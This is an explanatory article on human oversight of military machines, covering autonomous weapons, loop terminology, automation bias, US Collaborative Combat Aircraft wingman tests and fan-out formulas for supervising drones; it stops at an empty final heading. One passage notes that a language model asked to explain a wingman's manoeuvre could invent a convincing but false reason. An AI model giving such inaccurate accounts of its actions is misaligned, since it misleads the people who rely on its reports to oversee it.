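# Human oversight of autonomous weapons, uncrewed wingmen and AI decision support in the military

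## What does it mean for a person to oversee a military machine?

Human oversight means at least one person supervises a machine, usually with the authority to change what it does or reverse its effects. In the military, the machine can be a drone, a missile battery or a program that sorts surveillance images. The person can be a pilot, a soldier at a radar screen or an officer on a targeting staff.

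Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, against missiles, radars and warships. They generally use them where there are no civilians, and often with a person supervising, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes how armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly before the attack, in software that helps staffs plan strikes, pick targets and judge the results.

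### Three jobs

The overseer's most familiar job is steering. An "uncrewed" aircraft has nobody aboard, but a crew on the ground flies it over a data link, points its camera and fires its weapons. The drones that made headlines in the 2000s and 2010s worked this way, with relatively little automation and a person in control of the weapons at all times (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*).

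Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes, but leaves moment-to-moment control to the machine. For example, when a Patriot air-defence battery is in automatic mode, its software detects an incoming missile, checks it against rules that people wrote beforehand and launches an interceptor. The operator does not aim, but watches the system and can halt it.

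The third job is approving what software recommends. Decision-support software gathers and ranks information or proposes an action. An officer accepts or rejects the recommendation, and someone else, perhaps in another country, carries out the strike. One person can also do several of these jobs in the same hour. For example, a fighter pilot supervises the flying of an uncrewed wingman, a combat drone that takes general orders, and may also have to approve its shots.

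### The kill chain

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps in the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To see where each job falls among them, suppose a drone is patrolling above a road and a vehicle comes into view.

Finding the vehicle means only that a sensor has picked up something that might matter. To fix it, people turn more sensors on it until they have identified it and located it precisely enough to hit. They then track it, and if it disappears into a tunnel they may have to fix it, or even find it, again. In the step called "target", staff check the vehicle against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of things nobody may strike. They also estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The most important part of this step is target validation, the check that the vehicle is what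 they think it is and that they may lawfully attack it. Engaging means confirming that the vehicle is hostile, sending the order and firing. Afterwards, staff use sensors to examine what is left, and analysts assess whether the strike did what the commander wanted.

The table shows a typical division of work. Real units vary.

| Step | Steering a remotely piloted drone | Supervising an air-defence weapon in automatic mode | Approving a target that software proposes |
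|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew searches with the camera | Radar and software detect the object | Software searches the sensor feeds |
| Fix | Crew and analysts identify it | Software classifies it by preset rules | Software labels it; the approver may check the evidence |
| Track | Crew keeps it in view | Software follows it | Software or another unit follows it |
| Target | Crew and commanders validate and approve | Software applies rules that people set earlier | **The officer validates, then approves or refuses** |
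| Engage | **Crew fires** | **Weapon fires unless the operator stops it** | Another crew or weapon carries out the order |
| Assess | Crew and analysts look at the damage | Operator watches and can halt further fire | Analysts judge the result, sometimes with software |

How much time these people have depends on whether anyone expected the target. For planned strikes, US air staffs usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing one day's orders. An unplanned target may leave them minutes, so they carry out the steps at the same time. An armed drone shortens the process further. When the aircraft that spots the vehicle can also attack it, the find and fix steps almost merge, and the target and engage steps may go ahead without lengthy coordination and approval. The US Air Force acknowledges that less time to coordinate means more risk, and it lists friendly fire and harm to non-combatants among the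 things commanders should weigh.

The person who fires a weapon is not always the person who decides to fire it. The weapon's operator normally has the authority to engage a planned target, but may need clearance from a controller elsewhere to engage an unplanned one. For certain sensitive targets, the authority can rest at a level above the commander of the whole campaign.

### In, on and out of the loop

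Three phrases dominate public argument about human oversight of military machines. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each step before the machine takes it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

Scharre and Horowitz sorted weapons into those with a human in, on or out of the loop by asking who selects the particular target. A homing torpedo of the Second World War had a human in the loop, because the submarine's crew had already found the ship they wanted to sink and the torpedo's microphones only corrected the aim. Automatic air defences have a human on the loop, and Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing them in 2015. Israel's Harpy has the human out of the loop. It circles over a wide area, looks for enemy radars and dives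 into one, and the people who launched it do not know which radar it will be.

People often apply these labels to whole machines. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes definitions that do this, in which an on-the-loop weapon is a robot that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it. Public officials talk the same way, and some cite a US rule requiring a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that no such rule exists.

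A person can be in the loop for one of a machine's tasks and out of it for another. When a fighter pilot shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range, a computer has identified the target, usually from radar, and the pilot has no picture of it. The pilot weighs that identification against the other aircraft's height, speed and friend-or-foe signals, then launches. Some missiles switch on their own seeker only near the end of the flight, and the pilot cannot call them back. The pilot is in the loop for choosing the target but out of it for steering the missile after launch, and depends on a machine for identification, with a few independent clues to check it against. "Out of the loop" can also describe machines as different as a toaster and a landmine. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

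The labels also don't measure how sophisticated a machine is. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems can count as autonomous weapons, though they generally run on simple rules and contain no AI.

### Types and levels of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, proposed a model that splits any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

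The model describes the degree of automation using a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards. Level 10 leaves the person out entirely. Levels 5 and 6 roughly match what soldiers call "in the loop" and "on the loop".

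Rating a system's automation separately for four functions provides more detail than a single loop label. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles. THAAD has fairly high automation in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low automation in acting, because a person controls the launch. The label "human in the loop" is true of THAAD but describes only the last of these functions.

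Under the model's guidelines, designers may automate the first two functions heavily, especially with very reliable software, but should automate decisions only moderately where lives are at stake, so that a person takes part in the reasoning and makes the final choice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo support this with an experiment that Rovira and colleagues published in 2007. Participants looked at a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. Some got only a list of possible pairings with distances and similar facts. Others got recommendations, as a ranked list, a top three or a single best choice. The recommendations were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another.

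When the software was right, recommendations helped more than plain information did and sped up decisions. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped drastically among people given recommendations, including those who had the full ranked list, but not among people given plain information. Errors did more harm when the software was more reliable, presumably because people who rarely meet an error stop looking for one. Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias.

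These were simulations, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with critics that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The four functions are useful for analyzing a system but less useful for predicting what a tired crew will do with it.

### The vehicle on the road

If the drone is given recognition software, the program scans the video, draws a box around the vehicle and labels it "rocket launcher". These tasks are acquisition and analysis. The program doesn't recommend or fire anything, so the decision and the action stay at level 1 on the model's scale, entirely with the officer, who watches the screen, obtains approval and presses the button.

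By the time she is asked to approve the strike, the program has already picked this vehicle out of the traffic, so she is not looking at the one behind it. It has also classified a blurred shape with a long tube on top as something her rules allow her to strike. Had the label read "lorry with pipes", nobody would have asked for a strike. If her screen shows only a still image, without the previous minute of video, she will not see the workmen who loaded the pipes. She is free to refuse, but nearly all the information she could base a refusal on has come through the software.

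This seems to conflict with the experiment, in which automated information did no harm even when it was faulty. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation mostly resolves the conflict. Plain information left the raw data in view and made people work out the value of each option themselves, but a one-word label such as "rocket launcher" does neither. The label counts as analysis in the model's terms, but it works as a recommendation for someone whose job is to strike rocket launchers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that even when a human makes the entire decision, the way a system presents a target can lead that person to take its assessment for granted.

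Designers still have a good reason to have the computer find the target and leave the person only the release of the weapon. This division frees attention, which a crew under fire needs. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulation. When the computer located and identified the target and the pilots only released the weapon, they made smaller errors in a separate manual tracking task than when they did all the targeting themselves.

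### Five conditions for effective oversight

The officer's approval is a real check only if she has information about the situation, an understanding of what the software does and how it fails, time to use both, the authority to refuse, and a means of intervening that works. Diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for a standard much like this.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more philosophical version in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk and ask when a person can reliably do that. The person must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know about the danger and the remedy (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

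Epistemic access consists of information and understanding, and a person can have one without the other. For example, software might catch nine out of ten rocket launchers and wrongly flag only one lorry in twenty. On a road with 1,000 lorries and 10 launchers, it would flag 9 launchers and 50 lorries, so about five flags in six would be wrong. An officer who has a perfect picture of the vehicle but doesn't know how often the flags are wrong will trust the label far too much. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight.

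Sterz and colleagues don't list time as a separate condition for oversight, but their other conditions depend on it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that people supervising air defences may be unable to stop a wrong shot, though they can shut the system down before the next one. Having too little to do is also a problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, and they count this as a loss of self-control. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds a cause that is relevant to the military, which is that someone threatened by another person is no longer in control of their own actions.

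Causal power requires both authority and a working control. Without either, the person has what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an organisation that disregards whatever the person does. How long a person keeps this power depends on the weapon. A crew can redirect a recent Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, but nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile, so an objection is useful only before launch.

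None of the five conditions covers fitting intentions. An officer can meet all five and still not care whether the vehicle carries pipes, and no interface will fix that. The first three conditions in Sterz and colleagues' list are together enough to make a person morally responsible. If one is missing, it is hard to justify blaming the officer for the result.

### When a recommendation and an autonomous weapon raise the same problem

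In principle, decision-support software is distinct from autonomous weapons. The ICRC holds that software supplying information to a weapon does not make it an autonomous weapon if there is a human decision-maker, so a great deal depends on what that person does.

The same recognition program can be used in a loitering munition or in a headquarters. If it mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a rocket launcher, the munition dives on the lorry. In the headquarters, the program adds the lorry to a list, and an officer with a few seconds and a one-word label approves it. The lorry is destroyed in both cases. The people who selected the training images, set the threshold for a match and drew the search area made the choices that mattered, perhaps months earlier.

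Wood and colleagues warn against lumping such systems together, because criticism of one often fails to apply to another. They worry that people will hand over a grave moral judgement to systems that recommend targets, whereas their main concerns about weapons of narrow autonomy are reliability and mistakes in targeting. The distinction is useful when staff examine each recommendation, but it fades when they approve recommendations without thinking, because their approvals are then only as reliable as the software.

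Even if an officer approves strikes carelessly, requiring approval means that no strike happens when the officer falls asleep or loses the connection, whereas an automatic weapon keeps firing if the same happens to its supervisor. This is an advantage of requiring approval, but an approved strike is not always better considered than an autonomous one. A commander who sends an anti-radar munition over desert after checking that the only radars there belong to the enemy may know more about what it will hit than an officer approving targets from a list.

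## How does a fighter pilot command an uncrewed wingman?

A pilot with an uncrewed wingman flies her own fighter and gives the second aircraft tasks, such as patrolling an area, while software aboard that aircraft flies it. US officers call the pilot the "quarterback", after the American football player who tells teammates which play to run.

### What the wingman is for

An uncrewed wingman adds sensors and missiles to a formation without adding a pilot, and a commander can send it ahead into air defences too dangerous for crewed aircraft. The US Air Force buys these aircraft through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. It wants them to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with minimal direction from the crews they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

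CCAs are meant to cost much less than crewed fighters. Their price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, says it meets the goal of about a third of the price of an F-35, or under roughly $30 million. An Air Force report to Congress, quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, describes CCAs as "risk-tolerant aircraft at a lower price point", which means that a commander can accept losing some. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. The drones could also confuse or overwhelm an enemy by arriving in swarms or on the flanks of crewed jets, according to Seck (2026) in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*.

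These advantages would shrink if every wingman needed a crew's full attention, as a remotely piloted drone does. A pilot alone in a fighter can't give a second aircraft that much attention, so she depends on mission autonomy, the software that turns an order such as "patrol here" into manoeuvres, sensor use and tactics.

### One order, from the tablet to the reply

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants her wingman to guard the airspace ahead of her. She uses a tablet to select a combat air patrol, in which an aircraft flies a repeating pattern over an area and waits for intruders. She then sets the location and sends the order.

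An F-22 pilot gave this kind of order to an MQ-20 Avenger on 13 February 2026, on a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Avenger is a jet drone that its maker, General Atomics, has used as a stand-in for CCAs for more than five years. Autonodyne (2026), whose software runs on the tablet, lists the orders as tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes and a combat air patrol.

The tablet's orders reach the other aircraft through the fighter's own equipment. On an earlier flight, in October 2025, the tablet sent an order through a module in the F-22 called GRACE, a computer that can run programs that are not part of the jet's original software. A radio in the F-22 then sent the order over a datalink to a matching radio in the MQ-20. The two aircraft do not have to be in sight of each other. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming*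 (2026) describes how a pilot in an F-35 commanded an MQ-20 through satellites in low orbit in May 2026.

The order starts a routine in the drone's mission autonomy software, which General Atomics calls a "skill". The routine for a patrol calculates where to turn, how fast to fly and where to point the sensors. Separate flight-control software adjusts the engine and control surfaces to keep the aircraft stable and on that path.

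The wingman then sends messages back over the link, and the pilot follows its progress on the tablet. In the F-35 test, the drone also sent the positions of other aircraft, which it had picked up from the position signals many aircraft broadcast.

The pilot directs the wingman through waypoints and orders rather than individual maneuvers such as banking left. She can change these if she dislikes what it is doing, but she has to notice first, and most of what she knows about its situation has come through its own software. Helfrich told a panel that pilots new to the job "wanted every bit of information" and tried to control every small action, but asked to see less as they grew comfortable. His remark is consistent with both a good explanation, that they had learned which details they could safely ignore, and a worse one, that they had stopped looking because nothing had gone wrong yet.

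The tablet may be a temporary solution. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, flew in a jet with one and told a podcast that it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone work its weapons, while thinking about a second aircraft. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said a touch screen might be the fastest way to begin experimenting but not the final design. Both companies build such interfaces, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the problems. General Cropsey of the US Air Force has warned that pilots could be overwhelmed by data, and it is still unclear how many wingmen one pilot can manage.

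### Who decides to fire

Under US Air Force policy, only a human operator may release a CCA's weapons. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, published after the first missile shot from a CCA in July 2026, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." The Air Force also promises that the operator will keep command of the aircraft at all times, but that promise may be hard to keep if an enemy jams the datalink.

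In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". His statement is compatible with the policy, but how much the human decides depends on the parameters, which the Air Force did not describe.

On a strict reading, the pilot picks out one hostile aircraft and orders a shot at it. The software steers the wingman into range, gives the missile the target's position and releases it, choosing only when to fire. This is about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts once a person approves.

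On a loose reading, the pilot could define the parameters by marking out a block of sky, declaring everything in it hostile for ten minutes and letting the software choose what to shoot. She would not really be deciding on each weapon release. The Air Force's wording seems to rule this out, but it leaves room for an intermediate arrangement in which she approves one target and the approval stays valid for several minutes. During that time the hostile aircraft might turn for home, or a friendly one might fly close to it, so she would need to see the change and have a way to cancel the approval.

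A remark by Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett is some evidence for the strict reading. Bartlett is director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, the squadron-sized group in Nevada that works out how to use CCAs. In Trevithick and Altman (2026), *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, he lists "the button I push to say 'target'" among the things to test. Having to press a button for each target would leave the choice of target with the pilot. But Bartlett did not say whether pressing it authorises a shot or only tells the wingman which aircraft to follow.

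The software already does much of the work that comes before a shot. In a demonstration that General Atomics paid for, an MQ-20 drone carried out a mock interception of a crewed aircraft. According to the company's announcement, *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept* (2026), the software used the drone's sensors to make "independent decisions".

On 24 February, during a large US exercise, an MQ-20 located targets with an infrared sensor alone, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026). Such a sensor measures the direction of a warm object but not its distance. A single aircraft can estimate the distance by moving and measuring how the direction changes. This method is harder for an enemy to detect than radar, but the pilot may be approving a target whose position is an estimate she has no quick way to check.

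| Choice | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which task to do, and where | Pilot | Flown, with an F-22 directing one drone |
| How to manoeuvre within the task | Software; the pilot can move waypoints | Flown |
| Where another aircraft is | Software, from the drone's sensors | Flown with the MQ-20 |
| Which aircraft to attack | Pilot | Simulated; live trial of the full sequence planned for Exercise Emerald Flag |
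| Whether to release a weapon | Human operator | Stated policy |
| The steps of the firing sequence | Software, within limits the pilot sets | Done with real missiles and digital targets |

### Two aircraft, with software sold separately

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production. General Atomics builds the FQ-42, nicknamed Vengeance, and Anduril builds the FQ-44, nicknamed Fury. The aircraft in the tests are prototypes, whose names start with a Y (YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A).

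For a pilot choosing whether to send an FQ-42 or an FQ-44 ahead, the main difference is where each aircraft carries its missiles. The FQ-42 can carry them inside its body or outside, while the FQ-44 carries them only under its wings. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that internal weapons help the FQ-42 stay hard to detect on radar, which could matter a great deal at the front of a battle. Neither aircraft can refuel in flight in its current form.

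A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California in April. General Atomics stopped flying the type for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the decision to buy from two companies.

The companies that make the airframes do not automatically supply the mission autonomy. The US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes this as "software sold separately". Six companies can compete for the work, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funding for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force intends to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

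All six must follow a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that one company's software can run on another's aircraft. By February 2026 Collins's software was flying on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A, as the US Air Force reported in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026). Later that month Helfrich said the YFQ-44A had flown with two different autonomy packages.

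This is a sensible way to buy software, but it makes the pilot's job harder to learn. Two programs can accept the same order and fly it differently. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, described the various aircraft and autonomy packages as "not equal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. A pilot who has learned how one wingman behaves on patrol may have to relearn it after an update, even though her tablet looks the same. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, expects the exercises to show how software changes affect the pilot and her training.

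Jensen's unit also wants pilots to be able to question the software after a flight, as they question one another. He would like to ask a large language model what the software did at a particular time and place, and why. The answers would help a pilot understand her wingman if they came from the software's records, but a language model can also produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the manoeuvre.

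### What people did in each test

Most accounts of the flights come from the Air Force or from companies that want its contracts. They are detailed about what the equipment did but often vague about what the people did.

The October 2025 flight took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range. General Atomics paid for it, and Lockheed Martin and L3Harris, which made the radios, took part. An F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct one MQ-20 drone through what a company spokesman called a "hypothetical mission". The flight showed that the radios, the fighter's computer and the drone could work together in the air while the pilot gave the orders.

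The flight of 13 February 2026 added government autonomy software and a wider set of orders. The pilot chose the tasks and the MQ-20 carried them out. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) refers to a "live engagement". Both aircraft were real and in the air, but The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes the attack on a threat as simulated, so a bad shot would have had no real consequences.

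In the May test, the MQ-20 was airborne but the F-35 was on the ground. The F-35's pilot sent orders from a tablet in the cockpit without having to fly, watch for other aircraft or manage a radar. The test is therefore good evidence that the satellite link works, but it provides little evidence about a pilot's workload. Seck's account doesn't mention that the F-35 was on the ground, so a reader could easily conclude that its pilot was flying while commanding the drone.

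People from the Experimental Operations Unit also took over a YFQ-44A for a series of flights at Edwards. The US Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stresses that the people controlling the prototypes were neither engineers nor test pilots. This matters because test pilots are unusually good at coping with awkward equipment. The unit worked mainly on how to deploy the aircraft and keep it flying. Helfrich defended the early start by saying that an "85% solution" today beats a perfect one that never arrives, but he did not say what the early version might lack.

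The first live missile shot came in July, when a YFQ-44A released an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. Crews had first flown the aircraft with inert weapons to check its handling, then used simulations to check that it carried out an operator's commands precisely. This tested the missile's release and the chain of commands behind it, but because the target was digital, the shot could not test whether the operator would have recognised a wrong target.

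The Air Force did not say who the operator was or where that person sat, but it was probably not in a fighter cockpit. Crewed fighters flew beside both types of CCA that summer but did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone for the first time. The pilot gave what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This test is the closest match so far to the job the Air Force has in mind, because the fighter was in the air and the wingman was a real Collaborative Combat Aircraft instead of a stand-in. But it involved only one wingman, and the combat was simulated.

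In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and through tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. If software can coordinate the drones, a pilot could give one order to the whole group, but she would have more behaviour to predict from it.

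The same month, a YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120, from its internal bay and also at a digital target. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) does not mention a fighter pilot giving the command. So the Air Force has shown a fighter pilot directing a CCA and, separately, a CCA firing a missile, but it has not announced a flight that combined the two.

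Exercise Emerald Flag, in Florida in December, will be the first live demonstration of the whole chain, according to Bartlett. It will also be the first time CCAs join a larger force of older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power. He expects to learn about trust in the aircraft as well as about radios and controls. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to take part. As of 3 December they had only just landed, and the Air Force had promised only "limited details" after the exercise.

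### Who else could give the orders

The Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first fighter to direct CCAs. It is also considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX, and eventually wants to pair the drones with the F-47, a fighter still in development. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has nobody to share the work with.

A two-seat fighter would let one person fly while the other commands the wingmen. The F-15E already has a second crew member who handles sensors and weapons. Lockheed Martin has tried a similar arrangement in an L-39, a light jet, with a touch screen in the back seat. A second crew member would address Atwood's complaint about flying one aircraft while thinking about another. The two would still have to agree on who may order a shot, and in a fast fight the person commanding the wingmen could be looking at the screen when the pilot needs help.

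Australia has moved the job of commanding the wingman from the fighter to another aircraft. Its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed first for the Royal Australian Air Force, has flown under the direction of an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, an airborne early-warning aircraft converted from an airliner and fitted with a large radar and a row of consoles. Boeing reported that when an MQ-28 shot down a target drone in December 2025, an operator on the Wedgetail oversaw the engagement while a crewed fighter flew with the MQ-28 and supplied sensor data. Unlike the American shots, that test used a physical target, and the location of the human in charge was made public. Turkey's Kızılelma drone has also shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile.

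An operator at a console can give the wingman more attention than a fighter pilot can, and usually sees much more of the sky. But a big, slow aircraft like the Wedgetail has to stay well back from enemy fighters, so its operator needs a longer datalink, and if the enemy forces the aircraft to retreat, somebody else must take over its drones. A pilot flying near the wingman may also notice things that never appear on the console.

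D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, reports that the MQ-28 has since flown with an American two-seater, the F-15EX, during an exercise in the Pacific. This does not show that the F-15EX's crew commanded the drone. The CCAs that flew beside US fighters that summer took no orders from them, although the MQ-28 is not part of the American CCA programme.

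The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps plan to pass control of their drones back and forth during a mission rather than settle on a single commander, and they are working on common control systems to make this possible. A Navy pilot could then take over an Air Force wingman whose first pilot had run short of fuel. The new pilot would need to know what task the drone was on, which targets the previous pilot had approved and whether those approvals still stood. If the handover left that unclear, the drone could fire a missile on the approval of a pilot who was no longer supervising it.

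## How many uncrewed vehicles can one person supervise?

Published answers range from one to about a hundred, depending on how long each vehicle can operate without help and how much help it then needs. Under US civil rules, one person may fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2019 that military drones needed at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. An air force that wants each pilot to supervise several uncrewed wingmen has to reverse that ratio.

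### The fan-out formula

"Fan-out" is the number of machines one person can supervise at once with acceptable performance. Engineers estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended. Olsen and Goodrich use it as a measure of a robot's autonomy in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Interaction time is how long a person takes to understand what the machine needs, decide what to do and send the order.

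Suppose each of a pilot's wingmen can fly for 120 seconds before it needs a new order, and each order takes her 20 seconds. Once she has dealt with the first wingman, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough time to deal with six others. She can therefore supervise seven:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

With seven wingmen she never gets a break, because seven 20-second orders fill the whole 140-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

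Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting to the formula. People can solve only one hard problem at a time, so when two wingmen need help at once, one of them has to queue. A wingman also waits if the pilot hasn't noticed that it needs her. The corrected formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each wingman waits 20 seconds on average, the limit falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4. If a fight then starts, orders go out of date sooner. With neglect time down to 40 seconds, the limit becomes 40 ÷ 40 + 1 = 2. A pilot who took off with four wingmen, a reasonable number for a patrol, now has twice as many as she can supervise.

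This example is optimistic because it changes only the neglect time. In a real fight, the other two times would probably increase. Deciding whether to attack an aircraft takes longer than moving a patrol point, queues grow when every wingman needs help more often, and a busy pilot notices less.

The correction for waiting is rough because it counts some of the pilot's time twice, since she may be working on one wingman while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more cautious upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, and warn against reading it as a prediction.

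Neglect time is also ambiguous. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that it mixes up how long a robot can cope alone with how long the person thinks it can. If a wingman can fly well alone for 120 seconds, a pilot who checks it every 60 seconds does twice the necessary work, and one who leaves it for 180 seconds lets it fly badly for a minute. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

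### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the vehicles as independent, but wingmen in one formation face the same enemy, so they tend to need help at the same time. If a hostile radar switches on and four wingmen all need new routes, the fourth waits a minute before the pilot starts on it, and at 900 km/h it flies 15 km in that time. The average wait over the whole flight might still be short.

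The formula also assumes the supervisor has nothing else to do. That may be true of an operator at a console, but a fighter pilot has to fly her own aircraft, work its radar and avoid being shot down. If those jobs take half her attention, she can supervise half as many wingmen.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out with full attention | Fan-out with half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
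| Patrol, no waiting | 120 s | 20 s | 0 s | 7 | 3 |
| Patrol, some waiting | 120 s | 20 s | 20 s | 4 | 2 |
| Busy fight | 40 s | 20 s | 20 s | 2 | 1 |

The formula also leaves out the quality of the pilot's decisions, which is more worrying. Shorter interactions raise fan-out whether they come from a better display or from carelessness. If the pilot in the first row spent 5 seconds on each wingman instead of 20, the formula would allow her 25 wingmen. That would be useful if 5 seconds were enough to check a target, but dangerous if not. So a high fan-out is evidence of good oversight only if the people who measured it also counted wrong approvals.

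### Four drones in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on 12 people. Most were serving officers or officer cadets, and most had some flying experience. Each participant supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones started with routes and targets, and the participants had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. There were 7 unexpected events in the easier half-hour session and 13 in the harder one.

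Participants used one of four versions of the software. The simplest listed the schedule in a text table, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread the work. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds, which put the human on the loop.

Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed that a drone needed attention. They forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let it fly into a threat area without trying to turn it round. Waits of this kind made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, and averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue.

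When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted limit fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest drop was with the version that fired by itself. Automating the routine work had shortened the interactions, but people still had to notice when the plan had gone wrong.

The version that warned of busy periods did surprisingly badly. Participants fixated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones, and did not effectively control even the four they had. Only three people used each version, so this ranking could easily change in a larger study. The finding that lost awareness causes most of the delay is better supported, because the share of delay it caused did not differ significantly between versions.

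Cummings and Mitchell summarise earlier simulator studies, which put the limit anywhere from 1 to 12 for aircraft and from 1 to 8 for ground vehicles. The range is wide because some participants steered the vehicles by hand while others only set goals. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that in a simulated search for disaster victims, people who guided ground robots from point to point were at or over their limits with 12. Lee and colleagues then gave 24 robots to pairs of operators. Pairs who split the robots into two teams of 12 searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims.

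### One commander and a hundred robots

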